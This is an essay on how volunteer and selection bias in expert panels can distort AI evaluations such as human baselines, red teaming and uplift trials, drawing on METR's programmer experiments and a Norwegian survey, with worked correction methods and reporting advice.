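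Natural turnover does not solve this, even if a fifth of the panel leaves every round, because the people who leave may be the ones who found the developer difficult or doubted that it listened. Those who remain would then be friendlier to it than the original panel was. Fixed terms are safer. With three-round terms, a developer could replace a third of the panel each round and let former members return after a year away. This would be impossible in a field with only three chemists. There, the better protection is for several developers to fund the panel jointly through an independent body, so that no single company pays most of any member's fees.

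## Detecting and correcting for bias in who volunteers

A panel becomes biased if its critics leave over several rounds. It can also start out biased, because specialists who accept the first invitation may differ from those who refuse it. The direction of the bias depends on what the developer asks the panel to do.

Weak volunteers in a human baseline make a model look better relative to experts than it is. Suppose virologists would average 0.40 on a test and a model scores 0.35. If the best virologists are too busy to take part and those who do average 0.30, the developer will wrongly conclude that the model beats the experts. A hard, unpaid challenge could have the opposite effect by attracting mostly people who expect to do well.

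In red teaming, bias in who volunteers usually makes the model look safer than it is. If all the volunteers study human viruses, for example, the team may never ask the model about crop diseases. Statistical adjustment can't correct for this afterwards, because the results contain no data on flaws that nobody looked for.

Random assignment gives uplift trials some protection against volunteer bias, because it makes the volunteers who get the model comparable to those who don't. But the result still applies only to people like the volunteers. If biologists who enjoy using AI are more likely to volunteer and also better at using it, the trial will overstate how much the model would help an average biologist.

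### Why each invitation brings different people

*Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (Groves, Singer and Corning, 2000) offers a simple account of why different requests attract different people. Each feature of a request, such as its topic, sponsor or payment, has a leverage, which is how strongly it pushes a particular person towards or away from taking part, and a salience, which is how prominent the request makes it. A person who dislikes the sponsor may still agree if the letter is mostly about a topic they care about.

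The table applies this idea to three imaginary virologists and two invitation letters, one stressing the company and the fee and the other stressing the topic. Each virologist adds up the leverages of whatever the letter stresses and accepts if the total is above zero.

| Virologist | Company | Fee | Topic | Letter about company and fee | Letter about topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts AI companies | −4 | +2 | +2 | −2, refuses | +2, accepts |
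| Worried about AI | −1 | +2 | +4 | +1, accepts | +4, accepts |
| Wants the money, dislikes the subject | 0 | +3 | −2 | +3, accepts | −2, refuses |

Both letters get two acceptances out of three, so the difference between the two panels can't be detected from the response rate. That difference affects the results only if the three virologists would also judge the model differently. Groves and his coauthors make the same point about surveys, where serious error arises when people who weigh a feature of the survey differently also differ on what the survey measures.

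A virologist who is already worried about AI will probably give higher danger scores. One who distrusts AI companies might give high scores because they doubt a company's safeguards, or low ones because they regard its warnings as marketing. Before the test starts, a developer could ask everyone a few questions about their views on AI, then check whether the answers predict the scores. It could also ask a university to send half of the invitations. The university would have to say who is paying, so its letter would still name the developer, but less prominently.

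Payment can balance a panel that would otherwise consist of enthusiasts. In the survey that Groves and his coauthors use as an illustration, payment had less effect on people who already had a reason to take part because they were involved in their community. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* describes an experiment designed to test a similar idea, that people interested in a topic respond more readily and that money narrows the gap. It covered five topics, five populations and two incentive levels. *A low cost method to try to improve panel survey representation* argues that researchers would have to sacrifice less quality for speed and cost if they took the theory seriously when planning recruitment.

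### METR's missing programmers

The best-documented case of volunteer bias in AI research comes from METR's work on how much AI tools speed up programmers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer relies on the estimate from its second experiment.

The first experiment, which ran from February to June 2025, found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. According to METR (2026), the second experiment, which began in August 2025, had 57 programmers, 10 of whom had been in the first. They had a median of ten years' experience and contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 software projects. Programmers described each task they planned to do before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it, then recorded how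 long it took. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first experiment.

This time, programmers appeared to work faster with AI. The ten returning programmers were an estimated 18% faster (with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new ones were an estimated 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI may have made no difference.

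METR was mainly concerned that some programmers and tasks had dropped out of the data. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", because the same job would take 20 hours by hand.

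Random assignment can't correct for the tasks programmers withheld, because they withheld them before METR randomized the rest. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The true average saving is 30%. If the programmer submits only the first six, METR will measure a saving of 10%.

Some selection also occurred after random assignment. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they weren't allowed to use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly abandoned the slowest ones, the completed tasks would make working without AI look quicker than it is. Other problems could have biased the estimate in either direction. Some people worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long the task had taken. Others said the quality of their finished work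 differed between the two conditions.

METR concluded that its figures are probably a lower bound on the true speedup and only very weak evidence of its size. Based mainly on what participants told it, METR still believes AI helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Selection seems to have affected a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing programmers are probably the heaviest users of AI, whose results would be the most interesting.

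METR attributes the refusals mainly to higher expectations of AI and partly to the lower pay. The experiment can't separate the two, because METR cut the pay while the tools were improving. If METR had offered a random half of its candidates $150 an hour and the rest $50, it could have seen how many people the lower rate put off and whether AI helped those people more.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the published data and found an overall speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the others. To gauge how much the missing data could matter, TFD then assumed that half of the programmers and tasks were missing and that the missing ones were near the top of the observed range. This raised the speedup to about 20%. TFD presents this as a rough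 exercise, not a correction. The 20% estimate depends heavily on one person, because it assumes that AI would help the missing programmers about as much as it helped the programmer with the largest estimated speedup, 25%. The estimate could also be too low if the people who refused to take part gain more from AI than anyone who did.

METR is considering several new designs, including shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. These might persuade more people to accept a period without AI, though the pay might have to be a lot higher. Hale (2026), in *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI*, reports that many programmers would choose unlimited AI access over a 10% raise. Another design would assign each programmer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. This would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but METR expects even more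 people to refuse, and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect.

METR could also choose the tasks itself, as Anthropic did in its virology protocol trials. That prevents participants from withholding tasks, but a biologist who uses a model every day may still refuse to spend 16 hours in the internet-only group, or may agree and then quit after learning their group. An evaluator should therefore report how many people in each group quit after assignment and how many finished.

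### What changed when neurologists got a larger offer

Hawa and colleagues reported the characteristics of the neurologists who answered at each payment level in the email trial, which gives some idea of how payment changes who responds as well as how many. Women were 6 of the 32 who answered for nothing (19%) and 26 of the 84 who answered for $75 (31%). The two groups of invitees were almost the same size, so subtraction gives a rough estimate of whom the money added. The $75 group had 52 more respondents, and 20 of those (38%) were women.

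These samples are too small to show that payment attracts women in particular. The 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points, and the share of women didn't rise steadily with the offer. It was 28% at $10, 37% at $20 and 29% at $50. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 190 respondents in each group. The share who had finished their training more than 20 years earlier fell from 59% with no payment to 46% at $75, but that could also be due to chance.

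Even a real change in the mix of respondents would matter only if the extra respondents answered differently. Hawa and colleagues don't report answers by payment group, though their design would allow the comparison.

### Randomizing payment to detect bias

In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) tested for bias in who took part in a Norwegian survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. They offered different payments to randomly chosen groups, so the people invited were alike on average in every group. If willingness to take part is unrelated to the answers, participants in each group should give the same average answer. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, at least one group of participants is unrepresentative.

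Statistics Norway drew a random sample of 10,000 adults and invited 92% of them to answer online. Some were offered nothing, and the rest were offered a chance of between 1% and 10% to win a card worth about $110. The agency also had tax and employment records for everyone it invited, including those who never replied, so Dutz and colleagues could compare the survey's results with the actual figures.

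| | No payment | Highest chances of winning (7% or 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 45.7% | 51.6% |
| Said they had applied for unemployment benefits | 7.5% | 10.4% |
| How far participants' earnings before lockdown exceeded the population's | 18% | 30% |

The larger incentive raised the response rate but made the earnings bias worse. It could also have hidden a fall in employment of about seven percentage points. Among participants with the highest chances of winning, 58% had a job after the lockdown. An analyst who compared this with the true rate of 57% before the lockdown would have concluded that employment had barely changed.

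Dutz and colleagues also estimated that 32% of the marginal participants, who took part only because of the larger incentive, had been furloughed or become unemployed, compared with 3% of those who took part without payment. Yet the two groups didn't differ detectably in age, sex, immigrant status or schooling, so a researcher who checked only those characteristics would have seen no sign of bias.

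The estimates for marginal participants are imprecise because there were few of them. One estimate is that 102% had a job before the lockdown, which is impossible, but the excess over 100% is well within the margin of error.

### Working out what the marginal participants scored

A developer could do the same with a human baseline. Suppose it randomly divides 2,000 biologists into two equal groups and offers one a low fee and the other a high fee. In the low-fee group, 10% take part and average 40 out of 100. In the high-fee group, 20% take part and average 46. The formula for the marginal participants' average is:

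marginal average = (high rate × high-fee average − low rate × low-fee average) ÷ (high rate − low rate)

Here that is (0.20 × 46 − 0.10 × 40) ÷ 0.10, or 52. The high-fee group has 200 participants. About 100 of them would have come for the low fee and would average 40, so the other 100 must average 52 for the whole group to average 46.

This calculation relies on three assumptions. First, the developer must assign the offers at random. Second, anyone who would accept the low fee must also be willing to accept the high one. This is usually a safe assumption in a survey but less so with specialists, since a scientist might find a very large fee suspicious or have an employer that caps outside income. Third, the fee must not change how well people do once they have agreed. Dutz and colleagues found little sign that payment changed people's answers, but a biologist on a high fee might work harder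 on a five-hour test. To rule this out, the developer could raise everyone to the high fee after they accept and before they start. Everyone would then be working for the same pay, so any remaining difference in scores would reflect who accepted.

In this example, the low fee brought in weaker biologists than the high fee did. If the model scored 43, a developer who paid the low fee would conclude that it beats experts, while one who paid the high fee would conclude that it doesn't.

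The 52 reveals much less about the 80% who refuse even the high fee. Their average could be anything, and the average for the whole field depends mostly on them:

| Average of those who still refuse | Average of the whole field |
|---|---|
| 30 | 33.2 |
| 46 | 46.0 |
| 52 | 50.8 |
| 70 | 65.2 |

The most willing tenth of the field averages 40 on the test, and the next tenth averages 52. Scores can't keep rising by 12 points with each tenth, because the last tenth would then average 148 on a test with a maximum of 100. The trend must flatten or reverse somewhere, but the experiment can't show where.

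In Norway the trend from payment appears to have reversed. When Dutz and colleagues extended it in a straight line, they estimated that 77% of the population had a job before the lockdown. A standard selection model gave 83%, and the true figure was 57%. Their explanation is that some nonparticipants saw the invitation and declined it, while others never saw it. A larger incentive brought in people with higher earnings than the original participants, but a late reminder brought in people with somewhat lower earnings. Those still missing were a mixture of both. A new model that allowed for both kinds came closer to the truth on most measures, but still put average earnings before the lockdown at more than $4,100 a month when they were about $3,100.

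For a recruiter, this is another reason to record refusals separately from invitations that nobody answered.

### Four ways to correct the result

Bias is easier to find than to remove, because the usual corrections all assume something about the people who did not respond, and most need far more than 15 participants. To compare these corrections, suppose a developer invites 60 specialists and 15 take a test marked out of 100. Those 15 average 40, with a standard deviation of 20.

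**Weighting** gives more influence to participants from groups that the panel underrepresents. If half of the field works in government laboratories but only 3 of the 15 participants do, each of those three would count four times as much as each university scientist. Those three would determine half of the result, and the weighted average would be only about as precise as an unweighted average from ten people. Weighting would also work only if the three resemble the government scientists who refused, and they may instead be those whose employers are least strict.

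Bailey (2018) warns in *Designing Surveys to Account for Endogenous Non-Response* that weighting can't remove bias from factors researchers haven't measured, and may make it worse. In Norway, Dutz and colleagues' unweighted data overstated job losses by 2.1 percentage points among participants with the highest chances of winning. Weighting for age, sex, immigrant status and schooling increased the error to 4.6 points.

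**Intensive follow-up** means choosing some of the nonparticipants at random and trying much harder to recruit them, with phone calls, a higher fee or a shorter version of the task. Suppose the developer picks 9 of the 45 specialists who didn't take part, and 6 of them take the test and average 52. Those six represent about 30 of the 45, and the three who still refuse represent the other 15. If those 15 would also average 52, the average for the field is 49. The margin of error is more than 12 points either way, because the estimate for all 45 nonparticipants is based on six people's scores.

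The choice must be random because a recruiter who is free to choose will call the people they know, who may be more like the original volunteers. Success also depends on reaching most of the people chosen. The research centre J-PAL used to advise that raising the response rate in a subsample and giving that subsample extra weight would reduce bias. It revised its advice after the Norwegian results, and now tells researchers that a high response rate doesn't necessarily mean little bias. The three specialists who still refuse may be the most unusual.

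**Extrapolation from late responders** treats people who needed several reminders as a guide to those who never reply. In *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup*, Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024) developed a version that requires only a record of how many requests each person received before responding, rather than randomized payments. They applied it to a survey of students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Among respondents, men were 21 percentage points more likely than women to want to become entrepreneurs. The correction reduced the gap to 19 points.

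The method assumes that reluctance to respond and the answers follow a bivariate normal distribution. It also assumes that the answers don't change with time or with the number of reminders. A red team can easily break the second assumption, since a chemist who starts three weeks late may be testing an updated model. A specialist may also respond late because they were at a conference, which is no evidence about people who refuse on principle. If 5 of the 15 specialists responded late and averaged six points more than the other ten, the difference would have a margin of error of about 21 points.

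**Worst-case bounds** require no guesses about the missing people's scores. They are the averages you get by giving every missing person first the lowest possible score and then the highest. The width of the resulting range is the share of people missing multiplied by the length of the scale. With 45 of 60 people missing, the average for the field could be from 10 to 85. In Norway, where just over half the sample was missing, the bounds put employment before the lockdown between 30% and 83%. That range contains the true figure but is too wide to be much use.

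Bounds become useful when a field is small and most of it takes part. If a chemical subject has only 20 specialists and 15 of them give a model an average uplift score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the average for all 20 must lie between 1.5 and 2.5. A patient recruiter in a very narrow field might reach that large a share of specialists, though national surveys of the public rarely reach that share of their population.

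### Which methods work with 15 specialists

| Method | Main assumption | With 15 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized payment | A higher fee puts nobody off and doesn't change scores | Too few, unless developers pool their data |
| Weighting | Refusers resemble participants from the same group | At most for one obvious imbalance |
| Follow-up of a random subsample | People it wins over resemble those who still refuse | Useful if most of the subsample takes part |
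| Late responders | Those who never reply continue the trend | A warning sign at best |
| Worst-case bounds | None beyond the limits of the scale | Useful if most of the field takes part |

With so few people, follow-up and bounds work best together. In the example with 60 invitations, the bounds were 10 and 85 before the follow-up. Once six of the nine people chosen for follow-up have taken part, only the 15 specialists represented by the other three are still unknown, and the bounds narrow to 36 and 61. The new bounds ignore the sampling error from relying on six people, but they are a large improvement for six extra tests.

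Randomizing the fee costs little, but a developer with a small panel will learn almost nothing from it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the six-point gap between averages of 40 and 46, the developer would need about 131 participants at the low fee and 262 at the high one. At 15 participants a round, that would take about 26 rounds. Failing to find a difference before then is not evidence that the panel is unbiased. Dutz and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that had shown little sign of selection, and found it was too small to detect meaningful differences on all but one of its measures.

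A developer of any size can work out how high the missing specialists would have to score to overturn the conclusion that a model beats the average expert. Suppose the 15 specialists average 40 and the model scores 45. The field's average would also be 45 if the 45 missing specialists averaged 46.7 (0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 46.7 = 45). That is less than seven points above the volunteers' average, which is easy to believe if the best people were too busy to take part. If the model had scored 80, the missing specialists would have to average more than 93 to match it, so the conclusion would be fairly safe.

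None of these methods helps when a red team has missed a class of risk. The best option then is to ask the people who decline to take part. A virologist who can't spare two days may still spend five minutes naming the model ability they would have tested first. If several people who declined name one that nobody on the panel tested, the developer can recruit someone to test it.

### What to report

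*STREAM (ChemBio)* criticizes model reports that place a model above the human average without making clear how expert those humans were. Under its checklist, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts, developers should describe both the sample of graders and the people in a baseline, and report how closely human graders agreed. Developers should also state what result would have disproved the report's conclusions, whether they decided this in advance, and whether there was any notable disagreement over how to interpret the results.

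The summary checklist has no separate item for people who declined to join a baseline. A developer should add one, because nobody can judge selection bias without it. The statement could be as short as this: "We invited 60 virologists from a list of 75. Fifteen completed the test for a fee of $2,000. Twelve declined, five because of their employer, four because of the fee and three because of the subject. Thirty-three did not reply." From those figures, a reader could calculate the bounds and see that most of those who didn't take part may never have read the offer.

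The developer should also publish the invitation and say who sent it, because the sponsor and topic affect who accepts. If it corrected for volunteer bias, it should report both the corrected and uncorrected results. For repeated panels, it should say how many people had tested an earlier model.

In a very small field, these details could identify people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave sensitive information out of the public report, show it to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. The recommendation mainly concerns hazardous material, but it would also suit a list of refusals from such a small field.

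The number of people invited can change how a reader interprets a small panel's results. The three chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it uplift scores of 0, 3 and 3, a median of 3. If Anthropic had invited four chemists and one had refused, the median for all four would be between 1.5 and 3. If it had invited 40 and only these three had accepted, the median for the whole group could be anywhere from 0 to 4.
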